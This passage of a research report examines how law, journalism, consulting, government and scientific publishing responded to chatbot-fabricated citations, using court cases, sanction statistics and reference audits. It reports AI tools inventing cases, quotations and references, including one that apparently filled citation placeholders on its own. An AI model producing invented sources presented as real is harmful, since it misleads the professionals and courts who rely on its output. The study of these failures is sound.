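The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of US lawyers, issued its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, on 29 July 2024, 14 months after Starr's order. In medicine, WAME's *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* revised the January 2023 recommendations after only a few months. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added guidance on AI-assisted work in May 2023, according to EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update May 2023* (2023).

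The Associated Press, a news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, published its guidance on 16 August 2023 (Poynter, 2023). In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett tells staff not to use ChatGPT for publishable content and to treat the output of such tools as "unvetted source material". These rules describe what Schwartz got wrong, and they came less than three months after his story broke. But Barrett does not cite any incident as the reason for them. The CNET affair had happened in journalism itself, and the agency had also just signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which would have been reason enough to issue guidance on using its product.

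A profession's first AI rule can also repeat duties that already existed. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* argues that this was largely true of the judges' orders. Castel sanctioned Schwartz and LoDuca without needing a rule about AI, using Rule 11, a general rule of federal procedure that requires a reasonable inquiry before filing.

### Fields with a long warning

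By the summer of 2023, anyone who followed the news could have known that chatbots invent sources. Later cases are therefore a better test of whether other professions were learning, and the best known of these involves an expert on misinformation.

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a maker of parody videos and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law restricting the use of deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings, to influence elections. In November 2024 the state's attorney general filed a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist and credited a third to the wrong authors. Hancock said he had used GPT-4o to help with drafting, and that it had apparently filled in placeholders he had left as reminders to add citations. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and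 refused to accept a corrected version.

Hancock knew about the danger, so more awareness would hardly have helped. If his account is right, he hadn't asked the chatbot for sources at that point. Most warnings before 2024 described people asking for references and trusting the answer, whereas Hancock didn't notice that an editing tool had added something new to his text. Only a final check of every citation protects against both mistakes. The lawyers who filed the declaration hadn't made that check either, although by then judges had been punishing false citations for well over a year.

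The US government had its first prominent incident in May 2025, almost exactly two years after the Times reported on *Mata*. The Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report on children's health that cited studies nobody could find. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber describes the sources as fabricated, probably with generative AI, and notes that officials first dismissed the problem as "formatting issues" and then released a revised version. Unlike Schwartz and Hancock, the officials did not publicly explain how the references got there, so other departments have less to learn from.

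Consulting firms had even more warning time before their first prominent incident. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review, commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000, of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that do not exist, and the press reported the errors in August. A corrected version in October disclosed the use of generative AI and removed a made-up quotation attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

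Deloitte had also received a more direct warning, some 20 months before its own report came out. In November 2023 a group of Australian academics apologised to a Senate inquiry into consulting firms for a submission that falsely accused Deloitte and KPMG of involvement in several scandals. One of the academics had got the accusations from Google's Bard, and Deloitte complained about them at the time.

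A Canadian case came to light later. Deloitte's Canadian firm had written a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of nearly C$1.6 million. The province published it in May 2025, before the Australian review appeared, so its writers couldn't have learned from the Australian scandal. But about seven weeks passed between the Australian refund and a local news outlet's report in November that the plan contained false citations. The firm could have used that time to recheck its recent reports for governments. Deloitte Canada said that it had used AI selectively, to support a small number of citations.

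More such cases surfaced in 2026, including the KPMG report and the South African white paper, though their writers may not have heard about the Deloitte incident beforehand.

In the Minnesota, US, Australian and Canadian cases, outsiders exposed the errors: the opposing side in court, journalists, or an academic who knew the literature. No institution caught them in its own review before publication. A possible explanation, according to Haber, is that generative AI reaches professionals as a consumer product that individuals adopt mostly without employer oversight. An organisation that has read every warning may still not know which paragraphs of a report came from a chatbot.

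### Lead times by field

The table lists the dates, with each incident dated from its first public report. For expert witnesses, government and consulting, the warning is the news coverage of *Mata*, because these fields had no earlier warning of their own that was as clear.

| Field | First usable warning | First rule | First prominent incident | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | None before the incident | Associated Press, August 2023 | CNET, January 2023 | None |
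| Law | Law blog, 21 February 2023 | Judge Starr, 30 May 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca*, reported 27 May 2023 | 3 months |
| Expert witnesses | News of *Mata*, 27 May 2023 | Judges' orders on court filings, from 30 May 2023 | *Kohls v. Ellison*, November 2024 | 18 months |
| Scientific and medical publishing | Drug-discovery preprint, December 2022 | WAME, 20 January 2023 | PLOS ONE retraction, reported December 2024 | 24 months |
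| Government | News of *Mata*, 27 May 2023 | Differs by country | "Make America Healthy Again" report, May 2025 | 24 months |
| Consulting | News of *Mata*, 27 May 2023 | None for the whole field | Deloitte's Australian report, August 2025 | 27 months |

According to a news report that Haber cites, the retracted article in the publishing row had 18 references that nobody could verify and that ChatGPT had probably produced. The table has no row for patient care because too few errors in that field become public to date a first incident.

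Several of these lead times depend heavily on the choice of warning and incident date. For the lawyers in *Mata*, the relevant date is the date of the brief, which cuts law's lead time from three months to eight days. Measured from OpenAI's caveat to the brief, it is 91 days. If only warnings addressed to practising lawyers count, law had no lead time. The lead time is short in every case, so it would be unfair to blame lawyers in general for *Mata*, whatever one thinks of how Schwartz behaved afterwards.

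Other fields are more sensitive to the choice of incident. CNET's errors were mostly bad arithmetic. If journalism's first incident must involve invented quotations, a better candidate is the case of a Wyoming newspaper reporter who resigned in August 2024 after AI-written quotations got into his stories. Journalism then had 19 months of warning, counted from CNET's corrections, instead of none. In science, a journal published and quickly withdrew an AI-generated picture of a rat with nonsensical labels in February 2024. Counting that as the first incident cuts publishing's warning from 24 months to 14. Government's warning drops from 24 months to 17 if the first incident is a draft school policy in Alaska that cited nonexistent studies, which the press reported in October 2024. *Kohls* could be left out of the table, because a declaration filed in court is arguably another incident in the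 legal profession.

The gap between early and late fields remains after all these changes. With any reasonable choice of dates, publishing, government and consulting had more than a year of usable warning, and consulting had more than two years unless an earlier case comes to light. Law had at most six months, even if the count runs from OpenAI's caveat to the news story.

But a long lead time doesn't prove that a field ignored the lesson. A profession that took up chatbots late, or whose readers seldom check references, will have a late first incident and so appear to have had plenty of warning. The table also includes only fields that had an incident, so it can't show how often a field learned enough from the lawyers to avoid one.

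Finding successes means looking for people who changed early and have had no known incident since. Blanco-González and colleagues checked every reference before there was any rule or scandal, but they had learned from their own test. The judges who acted in June 2023 had learned from another court. WAME drew on chemists and a publishing blog, in a neighbouring field. According to Zielinski and colleagues, a large AI conference had banned chatbot text by January 2023. Its organisers presumably knew the software's weaknesses better than anyone.

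The Associated Press's guidance is the most promising candidate for a lesson that crossed from law to another profession, because of its timing and because its rule closely fits Schwartz's mistake. But even a record free of AI errors since August 2023 would be hard to credit to that lesson, because the agency already had strict sourcing standards and the new guidance mostly applies them to a new kind of source.

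## Have lawyers learned from their own profession's cases?

No profession was better placed than law to learn from *Mata v. Avianca*. The failure happened in lawyers' ordinary work, with a tool many of them had already tried, and it breached a duty they all had. The judge published his reasons, and courts and bar associations spread the warning. The remedy, looking up each case, is also easy. If lawyers still didn't learn, expecting more from doctors or journalists seems unrealistic, because they would first have to recognise that a case about lawyers applied to them.

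That inference could be wrong. A lawyer may know the lesson and still not check the AI's output because of a deadline or a lack of staff, and people in other professions without those problems could make better use of the same information. So it matters why lawyers didn't check, as well as how many didn't.

### What Charlotin's list includes

Most of the evidence comes from Damien Charlotin's list of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the list in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the problem, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software. The list covers the United States best because US court records are the easiest to get.

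Charlotin includes a decision if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was not confirmed, and calls this a judgement call. He leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that the judge did not mention. Each entry gives the kind of error, the outcome, the tool if the court named one, and who used AI. Lawyers, people who represent themselves (pro se litigants in American courts), judges, experts and prosecutors each have their own label.

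Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain, not a punishment. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 decisions. Of the 1,492 American decisions, 885 came from people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of those 587. The US entries involving lawyers numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. By 23 November the worldwide total had reached 2,334, according to Robert.

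Other counts are similar in size. In early June, when Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases, the legal database Lexis had attached warnings about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, UNC Law Library reports. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

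Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from the legal software company Clio, puts the rate at one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases filed since January 2023. That rate understates the problem, because it counts lawsuits in which nobody filed a brief with citations and only the errors that courts caught.

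### Is the number falling?

The jump from 14 US lawyer cases to 207 probably exaggerates the growth, because Charlotin started collecting in 2025 and had to find the earlier cases afterwards. In the spring of 2026 he told Scientific American that the list had reached a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Robert's figures look even better, with 462 decisions worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November.

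Part of this decline will disappear as late entries arrive. The list held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that it held 2,203 by October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. The other 939 dated from 2025 and earlier, so the total for those years had grown by almost a third since late December. The first two quarters of 2026 are also now above the 350 to 400 that Charlotin mentioned in the spring. Late entries could easily bring the third quarter level with the second, but the drop in the fourth is harder to attribute to them. At its pace so far, the fourth quarter would end near 200, and adding a third would bring it only to about 260, although the most recent weeks are always the least complete.

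The steep growth in incidents seen in 2025 has probably ended. To judge whether lawyers deserve any credit, it helps to separate their own checking from the other factors that affect the incident count, which are AI use, the chance of discovery and the models' error rate.

AI use has risen. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI for at least one purpose at work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that 96% of summer associates (law students whom firms hire for a few months) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% in 2025.

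The chance of discovery has probably risen as well. Opposing lawyers have a financial reason to look for fake citations, since courts have begun to make the offender pay for the time they spend on them. Courts also criticise lawyers who don't look. According to ABA Journal, a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's nonexistent citations, and wrote that courts should not be the last line of defence.

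Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer versions also included more citations in each document and relied on less famous cases, which are harder to check.

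Recorded US lawyer cases multiplied between 2023 and 2025, even as the software became much less likely to invent a given citation. Heavier use and closer scrutiny could explain the increase even if lawyers were no less careful than before. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the recent fall in recorded cases. The experiment by Liu and colleagues doesn't contradict him, because the last model it tested was from 2025. If he is right, the fall isn't a sign that lawyers have learned. Fatigue could also have contributed. In December 2025, when Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day, he told Bloomberg Government that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much". A judge who has seen many fakes may also deal with the next one in a passing remark, which would keep it off the list.

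### Lawyers against people without lawyers

Comparing lawyers with pro se litigants is a better test of whether lawyers have learned than total case counts are. Pro se litigants use the same chatbots and file in the same courts, but they don't receive ethics opinions, professional training or letters from a bar association. If the profession's warnings worked well, the number of cases involving lawyers should have grown much more slowly than the number involving pro se litigants.

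On 9 October 2025 Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, downloaded the US part of Charlotin's list for a study, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Her download held 117 cases involving lawyers or their staff and 160 involving pro se litigants. Vaquill's download a year later held 587 and 885, which is 5.0 times as many lawyers' cases and 5.5 times as many pro se cases. If lawyers' cases had grown as fast as pro se cases, there would have been about 647 of them, so the actual number is about 9% lower.

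That is a very small gap for a profession that had received so many warnings, and the warnings might not explain it. If AI use grew faster among people without lawyers, their cases would have grown faster than lawyers' cases anyway. If it grew faster among lawyers, the comparison understates how much lawyers learned. No survey covers both groups, and the two downloads define a lawyer's case slightly differently. Even so, only a large difference in adoption would make these numbers evidence that lawyers as a group had changed their habits much more than the public had.

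Lawyers may have learned part of the lesson. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, observed that AI errors now often take the form of false quotations or misstatements of law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. This could be because lawyers have begun to check that cases exist without reading them, or because newer software finds real cases and then misdescribes them.

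### Who gets caught, and with which tools

After removing two misfiled cases and a duplicate, Pfefferkorn read the court orders in the remaining 114. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

Pfefferkorn's figures don't show that small firms are especially careless. Small firms make up much of the American profession, and she doesn't compare her figures with the share of filings that they produce. Their opponents may also check filings more thoroughly, for instance when an individual with a solo lawyer sues a company with a large firm. She thinks small-firm lawyers have heavy caseloads and little help, and see AI as a way to cope.

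Only 34 of the 114 court orders named a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, but Westlaw's AI products appeared in six and Lexis's in three. In Vaquill's later count, 117 US lawyer entries named a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers. According to *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, advertised that its method would avoid hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The paper's tests of the leading tools found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that these were older versions, but it also discusses an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

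A case involving State Farm shows how a lawyer can heed the warning and still file invented authorities. The insurer's outside lawyers admitted that such authorities had got into eight filings. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who used the AI said she had believed, wrongly, that the legal platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. A lawyer who learned from *Mata* only that ChatGPT can't be trusted might well switch to a professional product and feel safe. The more useful lesson is to open every cited case, whatever software supplied it.

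### Judges and prosecutors

Judges are well placed to learn from fake cases because lawyers file them in their courts, but some apparently have not. In June 2025 an appeals court in Georgia threw out a judge's order that relied on apparently invented citations from one side's lawyers. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes it as the first known ruling of its kind. Later that year the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings, according to Bloomberg Government. In May 2026 a California appeals court reversed a judgment in a case where Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI.

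These cases are few, but more than 60% of federal judges in a Northwestern University study said they used AI in their work (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). Judges do not face the sanctions they impose on lawyers, and a false citation in a ruling can do more damage than one in a lawyer's filing because later courts may rely on it.

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an ordinary internet search, according to the excerpt in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). If so, the prosecutor may not have thought of the search as using a chatbot, and a warning about chatbots may not have seemed relevant.

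### Heavier penalties and repeated errors

The largest fines have grown. In April 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York said fines usually ranged from $1,500 to $5,000. That December a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, and a firm and one of its partners in Illinois had to pay opposing lawyers a combined $59,500, Bloomberg Government reports. The largest US total in Vaquill's count, also from Oregon, is $110,204, including the other side's legal fees.

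Courts have also begun to remove lawyers from cases. In June 2026 a judge in Mississippi found invented citations in the briefs of both sides of a dispute, took all four lawyers off the case and barred two of them from her district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. Five days earlier another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. But severe punishment isn't entirely new. In November 2023, five months after *Mata*, Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, and the lawyer had to serve 90 days of it.

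The typical case is much milder. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries list a sum of money, and the median of those sums is $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*. Penalties vary by judge. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those in other recent AI cases.

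Some lawyers repeat the error even after a personal warning. At least one other lawyer was sanctioned for a repeat in the same week as the Alabama lawyer who promised to stop and then cited more invented cases. In a New York foreclosure appeal, a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that don't exist. The lawyer blamed formatting errors and cited more fakes, then admitted "a serious error" in a reply brief that contained yet more. The fake cases eventually totaled 23, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief included new fake cases. In Delaware, after opponents found a lawyer's fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but left the false statements of law in place (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need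 a Fake Case*).

These lawyers had more reason to check than anyone reading a news story. One likely explanation is that they wrote the correction the way they wrote the original, in a hurry and perhaps with the same software. Some also seem to have treated the complaint as a matter of wording rather than a reason to read the cases.

But most lawyers who are caught appear in only one case. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one, who together accounted for 12 of the 114 cases. One of the five had four cases within 30 days. The small number of repeaters fits the idea that lawyers learn from their own public embarrassment. The evidence is weak, because most of the cases were only months old and a lawyer counts as a repeater only if somebody catches the error again. If the pattern holds, lawyers learn fairly well from their own cases but much less from one another's.

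### Do sanctions deter other lawyers?

No study has directly measured whether lawyers have learned from their profession's cases. Rodriguez, a law professor in Brooklyn, comes closest with a review of federal decisions on lawyers who filed hallucinated material. Fines in those decisions ranged from $250 to $7,500. Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions are inconsistent and that they have failed to deter, chiefly because cases kept multiplying after *Mata*. The growing number of cases doesn't by itself show that deterrence failed, since AI use was growing too. Judges make the same inference when they write that lighter sanctions haven't worked.

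The economics support Rodriguez's doubts. Suppose that checking a brief takes three hours at $300 an hour, that one AI-drafted brief in ten contains a fabrication, and that courts catch half of these and impose the median fine of $3,000. All the figures except the median are invented. Checking then costs $900, while the expected fine for not checking is 0.1 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $150. A lawyer who cared only about fines would skip the check unless the fine exceeded $18,000. Most lawyers presumably fear a headline, a suspension or the loss of a client far more than a $3,000 fine, so the true deterrent is stronger. Pfefferkorn nonetheless told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

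A larger fine can't deter people who don't know they are taking a risk, like the State Farm lawyer. Sanctions may also teach lawyers an unintended lesson. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Nearly every incident with a serious error led to a serious consequence, but such consequences were much more common when lawyers misled the court, shifted blame or repeated the error, and much rarer when they confessed promptly. Lawyers who confess may also have done less wrong, so candour may not explain the whole difference. Still, a lawyer who reads these decisions learns that owning up quickly reduces the damage, which slightly weakens the incentive to check.

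A better test would sample ordinary filings instead of relying on sanctions. Researchers could draw briefs at random from courts that punish heavily and courts that don't, look up every citation, and compare the rates of fabricated citations before and after a well-publicised penalty. American court records are harder to use for this than scientific papers because the federal system charges by the page and the free databases have gaps.

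### Would outsiders find the lesson easier?

Some of what kept lawyers from learning from these cases would keep anyone from learning from them. A doctor or an official can also assume that a professional product's output has been verified, or fail to notice that a search engine's answer came from AI. People outside law also seldom have an opponent checking their work.

Other professions have one clear advantage over lawyers, which is how some of them organise their work. A lawyer can file a brief that no one else has looked at, so the lesson has to reach each lawyer separately, including those who work alone. A scientific journal or a newspaper has an editor between the author and the public. If one editor hears about *Mata* and starts checking every reference, the check covers every author who submits work, including those who have never heard of the case. The lawyers' record is therefore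 a poor guide to professions with such a gatekeeper, and a better guide to work that one person does alone with a chatbot, such as a clinician looking up a treatment between appointments.

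## Did science and medical publishing avoid the same error?

Scientists had a better chance than lawyers of avoiding fabricated citations, because chemists had warned them by December 2022 and journals have editors who can check references. The outcome is also easier to measure in science, because researchers can count the false entries in public reference lists. Several teams did so in 2026, and all those that compared earlier papers with later ones found a steep rise. In the two largest audits, the sharpest growth began in mid-2024, a year after the news about *Mata*.

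### Two audits of biomedical papers

Zhao and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review, from the servers arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The others were a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journals. The team found 95.1% of the cited titles in two large indexes. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread, and the team searched for the remainder in Google Scholar.

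The share of references still without a match was stable until late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025 the increase, which Zhao and colleagues count as hallucination, had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. SSRN hosts legal scholarship, but there is no separate figure for law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few invented citations, so a small number of wholly fake papers can't explain the total.

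Maxim Topaz's team at Columbia University, which also tested the 26 models, published its audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team used software to check 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Where a reference had an identifier, such as a DOI, the software compared the record it pointed to with the reference as written. If the two disagreed, the software searched four databases for the cited title and counted the reference as fabricated only if none of them had it. The team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread across 2,810 papers.

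News reports about this audit quote two different rates. One is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference. The other counts each fabricated reference, so a paper with 18 of them counts 18 times.

| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| The same, per 10,000 papers | 3.5 | 21.8 | 36.1 |
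| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 4 | 51.3 (end of year) | 56.9 |

The share of papers with fake references rose about tenfold over the whole period. The "12-fold" increase in many headlines is in the number of fake references, and only up to the end of 2025. The two figures differ because some papers contain several fakes. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two, but a 2025 article on urinary surgery had 18 among the 30 references checked. All 18 fitted the article's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

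### Why one audit found so many more

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented citations in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in the same archive in more than three years. Their rate per reference is about 20 times higher. They estimate 27 invented citations in 10,000 references, while the Topaz figures for the end of 2025 work out at about 1.3 in 10,000 checked references.

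The main reason is that the two teams counted different things, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) shows in a side-by-side comparison. Topaz's team counted individual references that it could show to be fake. Zhao and colleagues estimated how many more references than usual had no match, without deciding which of them were fake.

The first approach produces few false alarms but misses many fabricated references. Topaz's team tested its software on 500 records and estimated its precision, the share of flagged references that really were fabricated, at 91%. So roughly 3,700 of the 4,046 flagged references should be fabricated. But Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software catches, so recall could be 80% or 5%.

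The audit also left out about 28 million references, 23% of the total, because they had no identifier that the software could use. Invented references are more likely to be in that group. When Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write literature reviews, 14 of its 35 invented references had either no DOI or a dead one. It is plausible that a little over 1% of the omitted references were fabricated, which would be enough to close the whole gap between the two audits. In a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one reader guessed that the most blatant fakes were among the omitted references. The reader also listed nine apparently invented references in a materials science article that the audit didn't cover, including one credited to a J. Doe and a J. Smith.

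The statistical approach can overcount or undercount hallucinated references. Anything else that has made real references harder to find since 2022, such as more citations of small journals in other languages, would look like hallucination. Zhao and colleagues also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fake that many authors had copied would pass as real. They repeated the estimate in several ways and got similar results.

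A third study offers a partial check because it included manual review. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how Nature's news team worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. The software ranked more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists then checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that doesn't seem to exist, 22 had real references, and 13 were unclear.

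That makes at least 1.6% of the sample, or about one publication in 62, compared with Topaz's one in 458 for the same year. The true share in the sample is probably higher, since the software flagged some risk in a few hundred more publications that nobody checked. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate to more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, which they call a rough estimate. The sample gave all five publishers equal weight and covered every subject, so it doesn't directly test either biomedical figure. Still, it suggests that Topaz's count greatly understates the scale of the problem, though that count remains the better evidence that particular papers contain fakes.

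### When the error is in the audit

High estimates deserve suspicion too. In January 2026 a researcher reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown, the author rechecked the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reports a fabrication rate of 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references.

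The original software read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. It copied too much text along with each DOI, so working DOIs appeared not to work. None of the 939 citations it called phantoms was fabricated. It also read no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those papers contained nine of the 13 references that were fabricated.

Zhao and colleagues' baseline corrects for much of this, because misreadings that were equally common in 2021 cancel out. It doesn't correct for additional misreadings if papers have become harder for software to read since then. The corrected rate of 0.14% is also lower than their 0.39% for arXiv, where the 50 surveys appeared. But 11 of the 13 fakes were in two papers, so a slightly different sample could have given a very different rate.

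The other remedy is to check by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious citation. The team then looked for the cited works and judged that only 295 of those papers had an invented reference, so the software's list alone would have overstated the problem tenfold.

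The increase remained after the check. The share of papers with an invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 (20 papers) to 2.59% in 2025 (275 papers), and reached 3.7% at the last of the six meetings. These figures are lower bounds because the software considered only citations that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences.

Careful checking can still miss fake citations that closely resemble real papers. Eight of the 13 fakes in the corrected survey study had titles so similar to real ones that the software first classed them as partial matches. Two others had a real paper's arXiv number but the wrong title and false authors, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm them.

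### A year of warning

Both large audits date the sharpest growth to mid-2024, a year after *Mata* made the news and about 18 months after the chemists' warning. The retraction listed as publishing's first prominent incident in the table of lead times came half a year later, so the problem was already growing before it drew much attention outside the field.

Publication delay is a partial excuse for journals. Articles typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those published in mid-2024 were submitted between about December 2023 and March 2024, seven to ten months after the news about *Mata*. Preprints appear almost at once, but their sharpest growth also began in mid-2024.

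The rise came surprisingly late, since scientists had taken up chatbots for writing by early 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a change in the tools explains the timing. By 2024 chatbots could search the web, and research assistants built on them added citations automatically. If so, scientists may have learned in 2023 not to ask a chatbot for references and then trusted newer tools that seemed to look them up, much as the State Farm lawyer trusted her legal platform. Nobody has tested this idea, and growing use of chatbots is a simpler explanation.

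Growing use of AI, however, could explain the whole rise in fabricated references only if no more than about 7% of biomedical papers in 2023 had AI help with the writing. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of such help, and papers then contained almost 13 times as many fabricated references on average as in 2023. If the 2023 share was higher than 7%, AI-assisted papers contained more fabricated references on average in 2025 than in 2023, even though the models had improved. The calculation is rough, because a paper can show signs of AI in its prose and still have a reference list compiled without it.

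Expertise did not protect authors either. The researchers in the Sakai study work on language models. In computing education, four researchers warned in a 2023 keynote that hallucinated references would start to appear in the field's papers. Three of them later co-wrote *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), which found three such references at the field's main American conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3% of papers. The warning came from inside the field and described the exact error, but did not prevent it.

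Inexperience probably made the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues compared papers that cite nonexistent work with others from the same field and month. The papers with nonexistent citations had senior authors with 62.1% fewer earlier papers on arXiv, 73.2% fewer on SSRN, and only 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. Small teams also cited nonexistent work at higher rates than large ones. Pfefferkorn similarly found many solo practices in the American court cases, but the evidence from Zhao and colleagues is stronger because they had a comparison group. People who work alone or are new to a field have fewer colleagues to warn them or spot a strange reference.

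Scientists know about the lawyers' error. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, liken their findings to the legal brief with invented cases. They checked four conferences on high-performance computing and found no citations of nonexistent titles in the 2021 papers. In 2025 they found 38, some of them rewordings of real titles, in 13 of 353 papers. *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools*, an article for scientific authors, also uses a legal case as its example. But both papers use the legal cases only to illustrate a problem that science already had, and neither describes a journal that changed its practice because of the lawyers.

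All four of those computing conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and no paper disclosed using it for citations. So by 2025 researchers in these fields knew about the problem and had a disclosure rule, but many still weren't checking their references. Tay (2025), a librarian, shows in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that this habit is older than ChatGPT. Tay traced one nonexistent article to papers dated 2019 and 2021. Authors had apparently copied the reference from one another, and Google Scholar had listed it as if it were real. In a later piece, Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they pasted in ready-made reference data without checking it. Chatbots have added many more false references for such authors to copy.

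### What editors stop

Editors stop many errors before publication, so the published record contains only those they missed. Joe Shockman, chief executive of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Shockman sells the software, and a flagged citation isn't always fake, but publishers' own accounts support the same conclusion.

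Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, rejected about a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. The publisher Frontiers says its software finds possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts, some of which turn out to be harmless. The Science family of journals, which checks references automatically, said it had found no false citations in its published papers, according to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

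However, Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of apparently invented references in preprints survived into the journal version. They followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in PubMed Central. If editors were stopping nine fakes in ten, one might expect far fewer to survive.

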